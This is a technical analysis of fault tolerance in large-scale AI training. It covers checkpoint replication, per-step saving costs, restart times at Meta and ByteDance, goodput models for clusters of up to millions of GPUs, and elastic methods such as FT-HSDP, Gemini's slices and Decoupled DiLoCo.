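The estimated risk of loss is the number of steps times the number of groups that share copies, times the chance that all k members of a group fail in the same step. The example has 1,000 GPUs, 10-second steps, a 60-day run and one failure per GPU every 8,000 hours. Epoch AI gives one loss in 533 runs with two copies and one in 2.3 billion with three. But the stated inputs give one in 32,000 and one in about 140 billion, so both of Epoch AI's figures overstate the risk by a factor of 60.

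The 10-second window, on the other hand, is too optimistic. After a server fails, its partner may hold the only remaining copy until a replacement has loaded it, which takes minutes. A run on 100,000 GPUs in 12,500 servers, with the same failure rate and length, would have 2,250 server failures. If the partner held the only copy for 10 minutes each time, its chance of failing in that time would be 1 in 48,000. About one run in 21 would then lose some of its state from memory with two copies, compared with about one in a million with three.

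Epoch AI treats the loss of every in-memory copy of a checkpoint as the end of the run, but a job that also saves to storage occasionally would only have to restart from an older checkpoint. Two copies in memory are enough to protect against independent failures.

#### Keeping copies apart

A bigger threat is a single fault that destroys both copies, which can happen if they are in the same failure domain. *TierCheck* describes a system with three levels: the server's own memory for software crashes, a neighbour's memory for server failures, and remote storage for the loss of a whole rack. The designers chose a neighbour in the same rack because traffic between racks is slower and they consider rack failures exceedingly rare.

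That may not hold on the largest clusters. On the 1,024-rack Meta cluster that Quirk and colleagues describe, a rack-level fault would occur somewhere in the cluster about every 10 hours. Not all of these faults would erase the servers' memory. If they all did, and the job restarted each time from a storage checkpoint that was 17 minutes old on average, it would lose nearly 3% of its time. Putting the second copy in another rack would avoid most of this loss.

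ByteDance keeps copies apart for a different reason. After a hang, its software may remove a whole parallel group, for example eight machines in a job on 9,600 GPUs. A copy inside the group would be lost with the original, so Wan and colleagues have each GPU back up its state to another GPU that shares none of its tensor, pipeline or data-parallel groups. They also wanted recovery to work without remote storage, which can fail too. ByteDance's platform recorded 1,104 errors in its distributed file system in three months.

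Replicas can sometimes serve as the copies. In Meta's newer system, a replica that returns after a repair fetches the latest state from the healthy replicas through their host memory. This doesn't work if the replicas divide the optimizer state among themselves to save memory, as many systems do. Zhao and colleagues' system handles that case by sending a neighbour only the state that exists nowhere else, which makes the regular save at least ten times smaller. It copies the duplicated parts only after a failure.

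### What saving at every step costs

Several groups have measured the slowdown from saving after every training step, the most frequent schedule that makes sense. The sizes in the table are for a full checkpoint at 12 bytes per parameter, split evenly among the GPUs.

| Source | Model and cluster | Full state per GPU | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 100 billion parameters, 128 GPUs | 9.4 GB | None measurable |
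| Wan and colleagues | 70 billion, 2,048 GPUs | 0.4 GB | 0.8% |
| Wan and colleagues | 256 billion, 16,384 GPUs | 0.2 GB | 0.9% |
| *TierCheck* | 40 billion, 16 GPUs | 30 GB | 10.7–15.1% |

The system in *LayerCheck* (2026) slowed training by 11.7 to 20.0% on a single eight-GPU server, even though it skips layers that have changed little. According to the paper, training has to wait when a save takes longer than the training step it overlaps with.

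The slowdown depends mainly on how much state each GPU has to move during one step. In Wang and colleagues' work, each GPU had 62 seconds to move 9.4 GB. Steps in Wan and colleagues' largest test took about 10 seconds, but each GPU had only 0.2 GB to save. In *TierCheck*'s tests, a 20-billion-parameter model had 15 GB of state per GPU and steps of about 2.4 seconds. Each GPU in a large cluster saves a smaller share of the checkpoint, so slowdowns of 10 to 20% on 8 or 16 GPUs are weak evidence of how much a run on 100,000 would slow down.

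Wan and colleagues provide the best evidence about large runs. Their system sends backups during the forward and backward passes, in small chunks between the job's own messages, and only the optimizer waits until each GPU has saved its own state. On 16,384 GPUs, this stopped training for 0.02 seconds per save. A conventional save at every step stopped training for 13 seconds and cut its speed by 57%, while a method modelled on Wang and colleagues' system cut the speed by 3%. The test used L20 GPUs, which are slower than the Hopper GPUs in ByteDance's long production runs. Nobody has published a similar measurement at 100,000 GPUs.

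One option for smaller clusters is to save less data at a time. The *TierCheck* system makes a full checkpoint only every 50 steps. In between, it stores compressed gradients, keeping about 1% of the entries for large weight matrices, and replays them after a failure. With the slowdown limited to 3.5%, it could save every 5 steps, while three older methods needed intervals of 11 to 22 steps. Loading and replaying took about 9 seconds after a software crash, 18 after a server failure and 25 after the loss of a rack, not counting the rest of the restart. Replaying compressed gradients restores the lost state only approximately. Training still converged normally in a test with repeated failures, but the model had only 124 million parameters.

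### How often to save when saving is cheap

Young's rule still applies to these systems if c includes all the time a save costs, whether it stops the job or only slows it. In ByteDance's test on 16,384 GPUs, a 0.9% slowdown on a 10-second step comes to about 0.09 seconds per save. At Llama 3's failure rate, the best interval would be

√(2 × 0.09 × 10,986) ≈ 44 seconds

or every fourth or fifth step. Saving and repeated work would then take 0.4% of the time, compared with 0.9% when saving at every step. A job can save only after a whole number of steps, so with these figures saving at every step beats saving at every second step above about 160,000 GPUs.

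Bandwidth also limits how short the interval between saves can be. *The Checkpoint Tax at 16k GPUs*, a personal blog post, argues that once the system is copying all the time, saving more often adds no overhead, so jobs should save as often as bandwidth allows. But its simulation assumes that a save takes 30 steps, and the small losses it reports for shorter intervals are possible only if each save finishes before the next begins. At the assumed copying speed, the interval cannot be shorter than 30 steps. Simulated goodput is 90.4% at 30 steps, slightly below the 90.8% at 60 steps.

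Even with unlimited bandwidth, saving more than once per step is useless because the job's state changes only once per step. Wang and colleagues put the average loss per failure at one and a half steps, since the newest copy may be incomplete when the failure happens. With Meta's 20-second steps, this loss is 30 seconds, or 1.7% of the time between failures at 100,000 GPUs and 17% at a million. Shorter steps would reduce the loss, but faster saving would not reduce it much further.

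A training run can save checkpoints to storage much less often if most restarts use a copy in memory. Suppose a job on 100,000 GPUs is interrupted every 30 minutes on average, but only one interruption in 20 requires a restart from storage. Those restarts would be 10 hours apart on average. For the 2-trillion-parameter model, with 12-second saves that stop training, the best interval between storage checkpoints would rise from 3.5 minutes to 15. The loss from saving to storage and repeating work from those checkpoints would fall from about 11% to 2.6%.

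## Restart time, and the size at which more chips stop helping

Faster checkpoints shorten only part of each interruption. In one test on 64 GPUs, *Leto* combined in-memory checkpoints with a spare server that had done some of its setup in advance. Recovery still took 88 seconds: 53 to repeat lost steps and 35 to finish the setup and load the checkpoint. On a large cluster, operators also have to find the faulty machine among thousands, and the chips can take minutes to reconnect. The whole job stops until this is done, so beyond a certain size, adding chips reduces the useful work the job does.

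### Finding the fault

Wan and colleagues report that even when a fault at ByteDance produces a clear error message, detecting it takes about a minute and finding the machine responsible takes another 2 to 15 minutes. They shortened detection by having every server check itself. The checks catch a crashed operating system within 2 seconds, a lost GPU within 10 and a dead network card within 30. Without them, these faults would come to light only when the job's communication software timed out, which Wan and colleagues say takes about 10 minutes in one part of their paper and 30 in another.

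Hangs take longer to resolve. One at ByteDance took engineers more than an hour and a half to diagnose by hand. The company's software now starts its own analysis when a job has sent no network traffic for 10 minutes. If one interruption in ten is a hang that has to wait for a 30-minute timeout, the average restart takes 3 minutes longer.

Failing to find the faulty machine can also cause more restarts, because the job may start again with that machine still in it. Si, Balaji and colleagues (2025), in *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs*, describe a Meta job on about 8,000 GPUs that kept restarting while its error logs showed no clear cause. Their software identified the exchange between GPUs that had stalled first, then the server that had first stopped sending data. That server had a broken network card, and the restarts ended once operators removed it.

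### Bringing the job back

Salpekar and colleagues measured the rest of the restart at several cluster sizes. On about 98,000 GPUs it took up to 10 minutes.

| Part of the restart | Time at Meta |
|---|---|
| Getting machines | Up to 5 minutes if the job releases all its machines; far less with spares |
| Setting up communication | 17 seconds on 16,000 GPUs, about 200 seconds on 98,000 |
| Starting the program, checking health, loading the checkpoint | Roughly the same at every size |
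| First training step | About 200 seconds, compared with 20 for a normal step |

On the largest cluster, communication setup and the first step therefore took about 400 of the 600 seconds. These figures are rough because Meta could not repeat such large experiments many times and the length of the first step varied widely. The list also omits the time needed to detect the fault, so the full restart time may be a minute or more longer.

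Getting machines is the easiest part of a restart to shorten. In ByteDance's tests, resubmitting a whole job took 454 seconds on 2,048 GPUs and 768 seconds on 16,384, while restarting it with new code on the same machines took 46 and 65 seconds. Most of the difference is time spent releasing the machines, assigning them again and rebuilding their software environments. If a machine has to be replaced, a spare that has already passed its checks and loaded its software avoids most of this delay. Spares cut ByteDance's average scheduling time by a factor of up to 10.9.

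Many restarts don't need new machines. Across 19 large ByteDance jobs, retrying resolved 22.7% of failures. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *An Efficient, Reliable and Observable Collective Communication Library*, found that network-link failures were the most common type in one GPU cluster over ten months of 2025. Technicians could often fix them by reseating an optical module or resetting a network card's driver, but the resulting timeout could still crash the whole job.

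Loading time doesn't grow much with cluster size at Meta, but loading can be slow even on a small cluster. *From Detection to Recovery* reports that loading checkpoints and training data took an average of 33 minutes over 20 restarts on a cluster of 504 GPUs. The servers read from storage at about 151 GB per second, just over a fifth of the storage's maximum speed. That adds up to roughly 300 TB per restart, or 25 times the size of a trillion-parameter model's checkpoint, so most of it must have been training data or repeated reads of the same files. Faster network links would probably have helped little, because the existing ones were not the bottleneck.

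Restart times therefore vary considerably between systems of similar size. *PHOENIX* (2026) reports that a 2.3-billion-parameter model on 64 servers took 150 seconds to restart. Wan and colleagues report that recovery at about 10,000 GPUs often took more than 10 minutes with conventional methods, including the time spent repeating training steps. Meta took about as long to restart on ten times as many GPUs.

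Restarting also takes longer because the steps run one after the other. Zhao and colleagues point out that in the usual design, GPUs start loading their part of the checkpoint only after the network connections are back. In principle, the two steps could happen at once.

### Why communication setup takes longer on more chips

Before training can start, the program on each GPU has to find the others, exchange addresses and hardware details, map the network and agree on routes for the data. Si and colleagues report that this takes tens of seconds on fewer than about 1,000 GPUs. With Nvidia's standard communication library, NCCL, it took more than 4 minutes on 96,000 GPUs.

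Much of the restart time goes into work done one step at a time. Every GPU's program first contacts the same server, and at 100,000 GPUs the last one waits 100 seconds to connect. The programs then pass information around a ring, which takes N − 1 steps for N GPUs. Beyond about 64,000 GPUs, the server's queue of waiting connections overflowed, and the server dropped some connections without reporting an error.

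Other work, including the calculation that maps the network, grows with the square of the number of GPUs. Si and colleagues measured 10 seconds for this calculation at 48,000 GPUs and projected around 100 seconds at 100,000. Quadratic growth alone would give only 43 seconds, so they must have either assumed some further slowdown or projected too high.

NCCLX, Meta's modified version of the library, removes several of these bottlenecks. It replaces the single server with a data store that handles many requests at once, which cut one stage from 18.5 to 4.1 seconds on 16,000 GPUs. Sending information both ways around the ring halves the number of steps, and a better algorithm makes mapping time proportional to N instead of N². NCCLX also sets up one group containing every GPU and derives the job's ten or so smaller groups from it, instead of building each from scratch.

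With these changes, NCCLX set up the group of all GPUs up to 11 times as fast as the standard library. An elevenfold gain would cut the 4 minutes on 96,000 GPUs to about 22 seconds. Salpekar and colleagues also used a customised Meta library but report about 200 seconds on 98,000 GPUs. Neither paper explains the difference, but the 200 seconds covers all the connections, while the elevenfold gain covers only one group, and Salpekar and colleagues may have used an earlier version of Meta's library.

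ByteDance had found a similar problem on a much smaller cluster of 2,048 GPUs, where setup took 1,047 seconds. Its engineers cut this to 361 seconds by replacing a data store that handled one request at a time. They then changed the order in which the program created its groups, so that the GPUs rarely all had to wait for one another. Setup then took under 5 seconds, and under 30 seconds on more than 10,000 GPUs.

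Much of the growth in setup time thus comes from software that engineers can improve. Even so, Meta's measured setup time rose about twelvefold when the number of GPUs rose sixfold. Salpekar and colleagues doubt they can keep restart time stable as clusters grow, despite heavy work on every part of it.

### 44%, 57% or 64%

Restarts were not yet a serious problem on 32,000 GPUs. Salpekar and colleagues report 95 to 97% effective training time for a job of that size. The job stopped every 157 minutes on average, so it lost about 5 to 8 minutes per interruption. If it had saved a checkpoint every 33 minutes, as Meta's newer system does, repeating lost steps alone would have taken about 17 minutes each time. Either the job saved more often or Meta's percentage doesn't count repeated steps as lost time.

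The 44% estimate for about 100,000 GPUs assumes a 10-minute restart and a failure every 18 minutes, and it leaves out the time spent saving checkpoints and repeating lost steps. Even if both numbers are right, the result depends on what the 18 minutes measures.

| What the 18 minutes measures | Calculation | Goodput |
|---|---|---|
| Clock time between interruptions, including a full restart each time | (18 − 10)/18 | 44% |
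| Average gap between random failures, which can also hit a restart | e^(−10/18) | 57% |
| Average training time before a failure, with none during restarts | 18/(18 + 10) | 64% |

All three calculations fit the definition of effective training time that Meta gives in an article published by PyTorch. The 44% figure would be right if a 100,000-GPU job had 80 interruptions a day and each led to a complete 10-minute restart. But the 18 minutes is likely a projection from an older cluster's failure rate. In that case, failures can also happen during restarts, and 57% is the best estimate. The true figure would be closer to 64% if a second failure during a restart often adds no delay.

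The choice of calculation matters much less when failures are rarer. With 50 minutes between failures, as the 32,000-GPU job's failure rate implies, the three calculations would give 80%, 82% and 83%.

Meta hasn't published a measured goodput for a long synchronous run of this size. The summary of a talk on Llama 4 at @Scale, Meta's engineering conference, says only that effective training time "degrades significantly" at 100,000 GPUs.

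At a goodput of 44%, the larger job would still do as much work as 44,000 GPUs that never stopped, while 32,000 GPUs at 96% do as much as 31,000. Roughly tripling the number of GPUs would therefore raise useful work by about 45%, or by 87% if goodput were 57%.

### The size at which useful work peaks

At some size the gain from adding GPUs disappears altogether. A simple model can estimate where, using the goodput of a job with perfect checkpoints, e^(−R/M). The job's mean time between failures, M, is m/N, where m is the number of GPU-hours per interruption. A job on N GPUs then does as much work as

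W = N e^(−RN/m)

GPUs that never stop. Each additional GPU contributes its own work but makes the whole job stop slightly more often. The net gain from one more GPU is

dW/dN = (1 − RN/m) e^(−RN/m)

which reaches zero when

N = m/R

At that size the mean time between failures equals the restart time, and goodput is 1/e, or 37%.

With a 10-minute restart (one sixth of an hour) and an m of 30,000, useful work peaks at 180,000 GPUs, which would do the work of 66,000 GPUs that never stopped. A run with 90,000 GPUs would do the work of 55,000, so doubling it to 180,000 would add only 21%. Even at about 57,000 GPUs, one more adds only half as much useful work as it would in a job that never failed.

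These figures assume that a restart takes 10 minutes at any size. If the restart time instead grows in proportion to N, passing 10 minutes at 98,304 GPUs, useful work peaks at

N = √(98,304 × 30,000 / (2 × 1/6)) ≈ 94,000

Meta's measurements suggest that restart time grows with N but less than proportionally, because communication setup takes longer on more chips while loading time hardly changes. The second row of the table keeps 400 seconds of the restart fixed and lets the other 200 grow in proportion to N.

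| Restart time | Peak if m = 30,000 | Peak if m = 47,000 | Peak if m = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes at every size | 180,000 GPUs | 282,000 | 600,000 |
| 10 minutes at 98,304 GPUs; only setup grows | 121,000 | 161,000 | 252,000 |
| 10 minutes at 98,304 GPUs; the whole restart grows | 94,000 | 118,000 | 172,000 |
| 1 minute at every size | 1.8 million | 2.8 million | 6 million |

The 10-minute restart time comes from Meta's experiments on 98,000 GPUs. An m of 30,000 is the rate on Meta's older RSC-1 cluster, and 47,000 is the rate during the Muse Wonder runs on Prometheus. An m of 100,000 is Meta's target for Prometheus, which Meta had not reached in its latest published figures. The change in restart time beyond 98,000 GPUs is an assumption in every row.

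Nobody has published a one-minute restart of a full synchronous job at this scale. ByteDance came close with a 65-second restart on 16,384 GPUs, but that was for a planned code change, with no fault to find and no machine to replace. For the most common kind of error on its production jobs, which ran on 9,600 GPUs, restarting took 93 seconds on average and up to 10 minutes after the software had located the fault. *Leto* applies its 88-second restart time from 64 GPUs to a job on 131,072 GPUs that fails every 0.23 hours, and calculates that the job would lose 10.6% of its time. This assumes that the larger job would reconnect as quickly as the smaller one.

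The existence of a peak also depends on the assumption that failures can interrupt restarts. If they can't, goodput is M/(M + R), and useful work becomes

W = N / (1 + RN/m)

This never falls as N grows, but it can't exceed m/R. With a 10-minute restart and an m of 30,000, a cluster of any size would do no more work than 180,000 GPUs that never stopped, and a job on 180,000 GPUs would do half that much. Under Meta's method of calculating the 44%, useful work peaks at 90,000 GPUs and falls to zero at 180,000. The three versions give different results for very large clusters, but in all of them the returns are already poor when the restart time is close to the mean time between failures.

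Meta plans to expand Prometheus to about a million GPUs. According to the model, even if Meta reaches its target of 100,000 GPU-hours per interruption, a single job on all million GPUs with 10-minute restarts would do the work of only 189,000 GPUs that never stopped. A job on 600,000 would do the work of 221,000. To benefit from the rest of the cluster, Meta would need much shorter restarts, or a way to keep most of the chips training while it repairs the others.

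### Would a restart take an hour on 600,000 chips?

In *SPARe*, Lee and colleagues argue that training is about to enter a "restart-dominant regime", in which jobs spend more time restarting than doing useful work. They project that a cluster of 600,000 GPUs would fail every 5 minutes and might need more than 60 minutes to restart.

The 5 minutes between failures comes from Llama 3's rate of one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, applied to 600,000 GPUs. At Meta's target rate, it would be 10 minutes. The 60-minute restart time has weaker support. Lee and colleagues reason that the time for important parts of communication setup still grows in proportion to N after optimisation, and conclude that total restart time will too. Scaling Meta's 10 minutes on 98,000 GPUs in the same proportion gives 61 minutes, but this assumes that the time for loading and the first step also grows in proportion to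 N.

If the 200 seconds of setup grew in proportion to N and the rest of the restart stayed the same, the restart would take about 27 minutes. Setup grew faster between 16,000 and 98,000 GPUs, roughly as N to the power of 1.4, and continuing that trend gives 47 minutes. If setup took 22 seconds on 96,000 GPUs, as the NCCLX result suggests, and then grew in proportion to N, the restart would take about 9 minutes. All these estimates are below an hour, and they vary widely because nobody has measured a restart on anything close to 600,000 GPUs.

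Lee and colleagues also simulated the 60-minute restart in what they call a harsh case. A job that relied on checkpoints alone completed no more than a few steps in the time that other methods needed for all 10,000. The exponential model predicts this, since the chance of a restart finishing without another failure is e^(−60/5), or about 0.0006%. Their own formula for the share of time available for work would give about 6% with the same settings. That figure is far too high because the formula leaves out failures during a restart, and restarts here last 12 times as long as the average gap between failures.

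Their conclusion holds up better than their estimate of the restart time. With a failure every 5 minutes, goodput would be about 0.4% if a restart took 27 minutes and 17% if it took 9. Even with perfect checkpoints, a job on 600,000 GPUs would have to restart in about 32 seconds to keep goodput at 90%.

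## Training on while one part is repaired

No published restart time for a large job is close to 32 seconds. But when a failure stops a job, nearly all of its chips still work and could in principle keep training. If one replica breaks, the others can leave out its gradient, continue with a slightly smaller batch, and let it rejoin after it is repaired.

Suppose that each failure stops the whole job for a time S, and that one of n replicas is then missing for a further time D while the rest train. The failure costs as much work as stopping the whole cluster for

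S + D/n

In conventional training, S is the full restart time R, and D is zero. If each replica has G GPUs, so that n = N/G, the share of time lost is

(S + D/n)/M = SN/m + DG/m

The term with S grows with the cluster, as the restart loss does. The term with D stays constant if replica size is fixed, because a larger cluster loses replicas more often but each is a smaller share of it. Engineers therefore try to move as much of the restart as possible from S to D.

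### Meta's replicas of 8,192 GPUs

Salpekar and colleagues call their system FT-HSDP, for Fault Tolerant Hybrid-Shared Data Parallelism. Their largest test ran 12 replicas of 8,192 H100s each across four data-centre buildings. Each replica stays within one building because its GPUs constantly exchange data, and messages between buildings take 30 times as long as messages within a rack. The replicas communicate with each other only to exchange gradients, so only that exchange has to keep working when a replica fails.

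The standard communication library, NCCL, controls data exchanges from the GPU. This is fast, but GPUs are poorly suited to complicated decisions, such as whether an error is fatal or which connections to rebuild. Meta's replacement handles these decisions on the server's main processor, while the GPU still moves and adds the data. It was about as fast as NCCL in tests with 2 to 16 members.

When a GPU fails, recovery goes as follows:

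1. The failed GPU's replica stops. The other 11 wait for its gradient until a 60-second timeout runs out, which is as long as three normal steps.
2. The survivors drop the failed replica from the exchange and rebuild their connections in a few seconds.
3. In each surviving replica, a lead GPU asks the others whether they had finished exchanging gradients. If all of them had, the replica updates its weights and moves on. If any had not, the replica discards its gradients and repeats the step. Its weights have not changed yet, so it doesn't need to reload anything.
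4. The survivors keep training. Meanwhile, the software replaces the broken hardware and restarts the failed replica, which means reconnecting 8,192 GPUs instead of 98,304.
5. The repaired replica copies the weights and optimizer state from the healthy replicas and rejoins.

Rejoining is harder than it sounds, because the others don't stop. While the returning replica copies the state from the end of step 99, they are computing step 100, so the copy is about to go out of date. The returning replica deals with this by contributing a gradient of zero at the end of step 100. The total is then

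g₁ + g₂ + … + g₁₁ + 0

which is what the 11 healthy replicas would have had without it. The returning replica receives this total too, applies the same update to the same starting weights, and begins step 101 with an identical model. It has caught up without doing any of the work of step 100, because the update depends only on the previous state and the total gradient. Healthy replicas that had to repeat a step after the failure, while others moved on, catch up in the same way.

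Copying the state has to finish within about one 20-second step, or the other replicas must wait. Before each step, the replicas also have to agree on which of them are up to date. When Meta emulated a job of 100,000 GPUs on ordinary processors, an early version of this check took 9 seconds, nearly half a step. Engineers cut it to 0.7 seconds before the real cluster was ready, and the check took the same time on that cluster.

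### One failure on 98,000 GPUs

Meta has tested FT-HSDP at full size once, with a single replica failure. Before the failure, each GPU ran at about 450 trillion FLOP per second, the same speed as without FT-HSDP. The GPUs in the 11 remaining replicas kept that speed afterward.

The failure stopped the whole job for about three minutes. The timeout, the new connections and the repeated step took about half of that time. Software that smooths the data centre's power draw added 45 seconds, and a bug added another 45. When the failed replica rejoined, it delayed the others by about 100 seconds, partly because its first step was slow.

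These delays add up to about 4 minutes 40 seconds, but Salpekar and colleagues give the total as about 3 minutes. The lower figure matches the measurements only if the two 45-second delays are left out. Meta had since found fixes for both but had not yet been able to repeat the test, so the 3-minute figure is partly a projection.

The reported effective training time of 80% depends on it. With a failure every 18 minutes, the job trains normally for 8 minutes, stalls for 3, and runs with 11 of its 12 replicas for 7:

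(8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18 = 80%

(The paper prints 11/18 instead of 11/12, which would give 68%.) With the stall as measured, the result is 72%.

Comparing 80% with the 44% for a full restart probably overstates the gain. If failures come at random, 18 minutes apart on average, the figures are 57% with a full restart and about 82% with a 3-minute stall, so the system does 1.4 times as much work rather than 1.8 times. At the failure rate of Meta's 32,000-GPU job, a system this size would fail every 50 minutes on average, and the figures would be 82% and 93%.

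### Google's elastic slices

Google has used a similar method for a complete production run. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), by Google's Gemini Team, the company trained the Gemini 2.5 models synchronously on several pods of 8,960 TPUs in more than one data centre. When some chips failed, the job dropped the slice, or group of chips, that contained them and continued with the rest. Each interruption delayed training by tens of seconds, compared with 10 minutes or more to wait for healthy machines. Throughput stayed at around 97% of normal while the slice recovered, which suggests that a slice was about 3% of the cluster.

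A single program directs all the chips in Google's system. If a slice fails, the program keeps running and can rearrange the job. In the more common design, each machine runs its own copy of the training program, and every copy exits when communication between them fails.

Over the whole run, the chips spent 93.4% of the time computing. About half of the remaining time went on reconfigurations to drop or restore slices, and the other half on rare cases in which this process failed. If a typical reconfiguration took 30 seconds, there would have been one every 15 minutes to take up 3.3% of the time. This fits the Gemini Team's statement that hardware failures interrupted the run several times an hour. With a 10-minute restart each time, the job would have been running only about half the time.

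About 4.5% of the steps were repeats or rollbacks for debugging the model. The remaining steps therefore took up about 89% of the time, or slightly less after subtracting the work lost to missing slices. Meta reports a similar figure, more than 85%, for pre-training on Prometheus.

The Gemini run is better evidence than Meta's test because it was a whole training run with many real failures. It also shows how important it is that the recovery software works every time, since the rare failed recoveries used up as much time as all the successful ones together.

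Google's *What happens when one machine dies* times each part of a recovery on a much smaller job, a 0.6-billion-parameter model on 48 TPUs in three slices. An engineer killed one worker process. The software took 13 seconds to detect the failure, then waited about 50 seconds for a replacement. Loading the checkpoint took 5 seconds, and the first step took 13. Including the remaining set-up time, training resumed after 1 minute 50 seconds, 88 steps behind where it had been.

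This demonstration used a mode that waits for the replacement. Another mode continues on the surviving slices, but it still reloads a checkpoint first, which the surviving parts of Meta's system don't need to do. In either mode, the current version of the training program exits if a slice fails while the job is writing a checkpoint.

The length of the shared stall matters more as clusters grow. The table estimates goodput as

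e^(−S/M) × (1 − DG/m)

for one interruption per 50,000 GPU-hours and replicas of 8,192 GPUs that return 10 minutes after a failure. It leaves out the cost of checkpoints.

| Stall of the whole job, S | 100,000 GPUs | 1 million GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes (full restart) | 72% | 4% |
| 4 minutes 40 seconds (Meta, as measured) | 84% | 21% |
| 3 minutes (Meta, with both fixes) | 89% | 36% |
| 30 seconds (within Google's reported range) | 96% | 82% |

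At 100,000 GPUs, any of the shorter stalls is a large improvement. At a million, even a three-minute stall is too long, because it equals the average time between failures. A job of that size would also have 122 replicas, while Meta designed its gradient exchange for up to 16. Fewer, larger replicas would avoid that problem, but each would take longer to reconnect.

### Learners that don't wait for each other

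In Meta's and Google's systems, the surviving replicas still have to stop, detect the failure and regroup. Google researchers have tried to remove this pause by making replicas less dependent on one another. They started from DiLoCo, in which groups of chips train separately for many steps before combining their weights. DiLoCo reduced network traffic, but every group still had to wait for the slowest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a version without that wait.

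Each group, called a learner, has its own copy of the model, its own data and its own optimizer. The software divides the model's weights into 24 fragments. At every training step, the learners send one fragment to a separate program, the synchronizer, so each fragment has its turn every 24 steps. For each learner, the synchronizer calculates how far the fragment has moved since its last turn:

change = old shared value − learner's current value

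It combines the learners' changes and treats the result as a gradient. A second optimizer uses this gradient to update the shared fragment, and the learners then overwrite their own versions with the updated fragment. They keep training during the exchange, which can take up to two steps.

The synchronizer waits only for a quorum, a minimum number of learners, which was one in most of the experiments. It then allows a short grace period for the others, as long as this doesn't hold up training. In a test with eight learners on two generations of TPU, requiring all eight gave a goodput of 84%. Accepting the first to arrive raised goodput to 100%, but the model's average score on vision tests fell from 37.6 to 25.7. With the grace period, goodput stayed at 100% and the score was 37.0.

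Learners that have been slow or partly out of action have processed less data, so the synchronizer gives them less weight:

weight = tokens × (tokens / steps)

A learner that uses full batches but completes half as many steps as the others counts half as much as they do. One that completes all its steps but uses half-size batches counts a quarter as much.

A learner that has been offline for a long time copies the weights and optimizer state from a healthy one. It stores the updates that arrive during the transfer and applies them afterwards. The transfer may take at most 24 steps, so that the returning learner's weights are no more out of date than any other learner's can be.

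#### The simulated millions of chips

Douillard and colleagues simulated failures on clusters far larger than any that exist. In the table below, the two rows on failure rates are calculated from their assumption that each chip fails once a year, and the other rows are their results.

| Simulated chips | 150,000 | 600,000 | 1.2 million | 2.4 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average time between failures | 3.5 minutes | 53 seconds | 26 seconds | 13 seconds |
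| Chips with the same time between failures at 50,000 GPU-hours per interruption | 0.86 million | 3.4 million | 6.8 million | 13.7 million |
| Goodput, one job without elasticity | 72% | 38% | 27% | 18% |
| Goodput, one job with elasticity | 88% | 69% | 58% | 40% |
| Goodput, 8 learners | 98% | 94% | 88% | 80% |
| Goodput, 16 learners | 99% | 96% | 93% | 86% |

Separate learners help because a failure stops only one of them. Splitting 2.4 million chips among 16 learners gives each one 150,000, and their goodput of 86% is close to the 88% of a single elastic job of that size.

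These clusters were simulated. The experiments used on the order of a thousand chips, and a simulator generated the failures. The assumed rate of one failure per chip per year is also pessimistic. It equals one interruption per 8,760 chip-hours, about six times Llama 3's rate. At Llama 3's rate, the last column would correspond to a cluster of nearly 14 million chips, and a million-chip cluster would be close to the first column, where ordinary elasticity already gives 88%.

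The assumed recovery times, however, are optimistic. Douillard and colleagues assume reconfiguration takes tens of seconds. The results for the elastic job are consistent with a stall of 20 to 30 seconds per failure, which matches what Google reports for Gemini 2.5. With the 3-minute stall Meta expects, the 88% in the first column would fall to roughly half.

The results without elasticity are consistent with restarts that take only 60 to 85 seconds. A 10-minute restart would lower the 72% to somewhere between 6% and 26%, depending on whether failures can interrupt restarts. The table therefore understates how much elasticity would help a job that restarts as slowly as Meta's did.

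Douillard and colleagues also claim "strictly zero global downtime", which means only that at least one learner is always training. With four learners on 2.4 million chips, at least one was training 99% of the time, but goodput was 73%.

### Effects on the finished model

Dropping a replica changes the training itself as well as its speed. With one of 12 replicas missing, each step uses 8% less data, and the random error in the gradient rises by about 4%. If the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, stays the same, the weights move just as far based on a slightly less accurate gradient.

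Salpekar and colleagues tested the effect on 256 GPUs, training models with 3 billion active parameters on 500 billion tokens. In the harshest case, two failures in 11,000 steps each removed three replicas for 4,000 steps. The training error temporarily fluctuated more, but by the end the researchers could not distinguish these models from the baseline by training error or by tests of coding, reasoning, mathematics and general text. Multiplying the learning rate by the square root of the share of healthy replicas reduced the fluctuations.

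That case has much longer outages than a real run, but far fewer of them. With 20-second steps and a failure every 18 minutes, a run on 100,000 GPUs would have about 200 failures in 11,000 steps, each removing one replica for around 30 steps. The models were also small. Salpekar and colleagues acknowledge that extrapolating from them is questionable, but point out that almost no company can afford to run repeated comparisons at full size.

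Decoupled DiLoCo departs further from ordinary training because its learners have different weights most of the time. The table gives average scores on seven text tests and seven vision tests, in that order. The failures come from a simulation of 1.2 million chips.

| Model and training data | Learners | Conventional training, no failures | Decoupled, no failures | Decoupled, with failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
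| 5 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 8 | 70.1 / 58.7 | 69.8 / 58.8 | 69.8 / 58.6 |
| Mixture of experts, 2.8 billion active, 170 billion tokens | 8 | 68.4 / 54.9 | 67.9 / 55.1 | 68.4 / 54.3 |
| 2 billion parameters, 26 billion tokens | 8 | 55.1 / 38.2 | 54.4 / 37.6 | 55.4 / 36.6 |
| 2 billion parameters, 26 billion tokens | 16 | 55.1 / 38.2 | 54.5 / 33.6 | 53.9 / 35.1 |

With eight learners, the differences are small and go in both directions. With 16, the vision scores are noticeably worse even without failures. At 2.4 million simulated chips, 16 learners score 53.4 and 34.3, so the 86% goodput in the earlier table comes with some loss of quality, at least for this small model.

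Douillard and colleagues expect larger models and more data to reduce the loss. Their test of longer training supports this for eight learners. After 1.3 trillion tokens, the decoupled 2-billion-parameter model scored 64.9 and 52.1, compared with 64.5 and 50.6 for conventional training. They also gave three versions of the 5-billion-parameter model the same fine-tuning. The version trained with simulated failures did worse than the conventional one on a test of general knowledge (18.3 against 21.4) but better on school mathematics (28.7 against 23.8).

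Google DeepMind (2026) reports that it also used the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, over links of only 2 to 5 gigabits per second. This shows that the system works outside a simulation, but frontier models are far larger.

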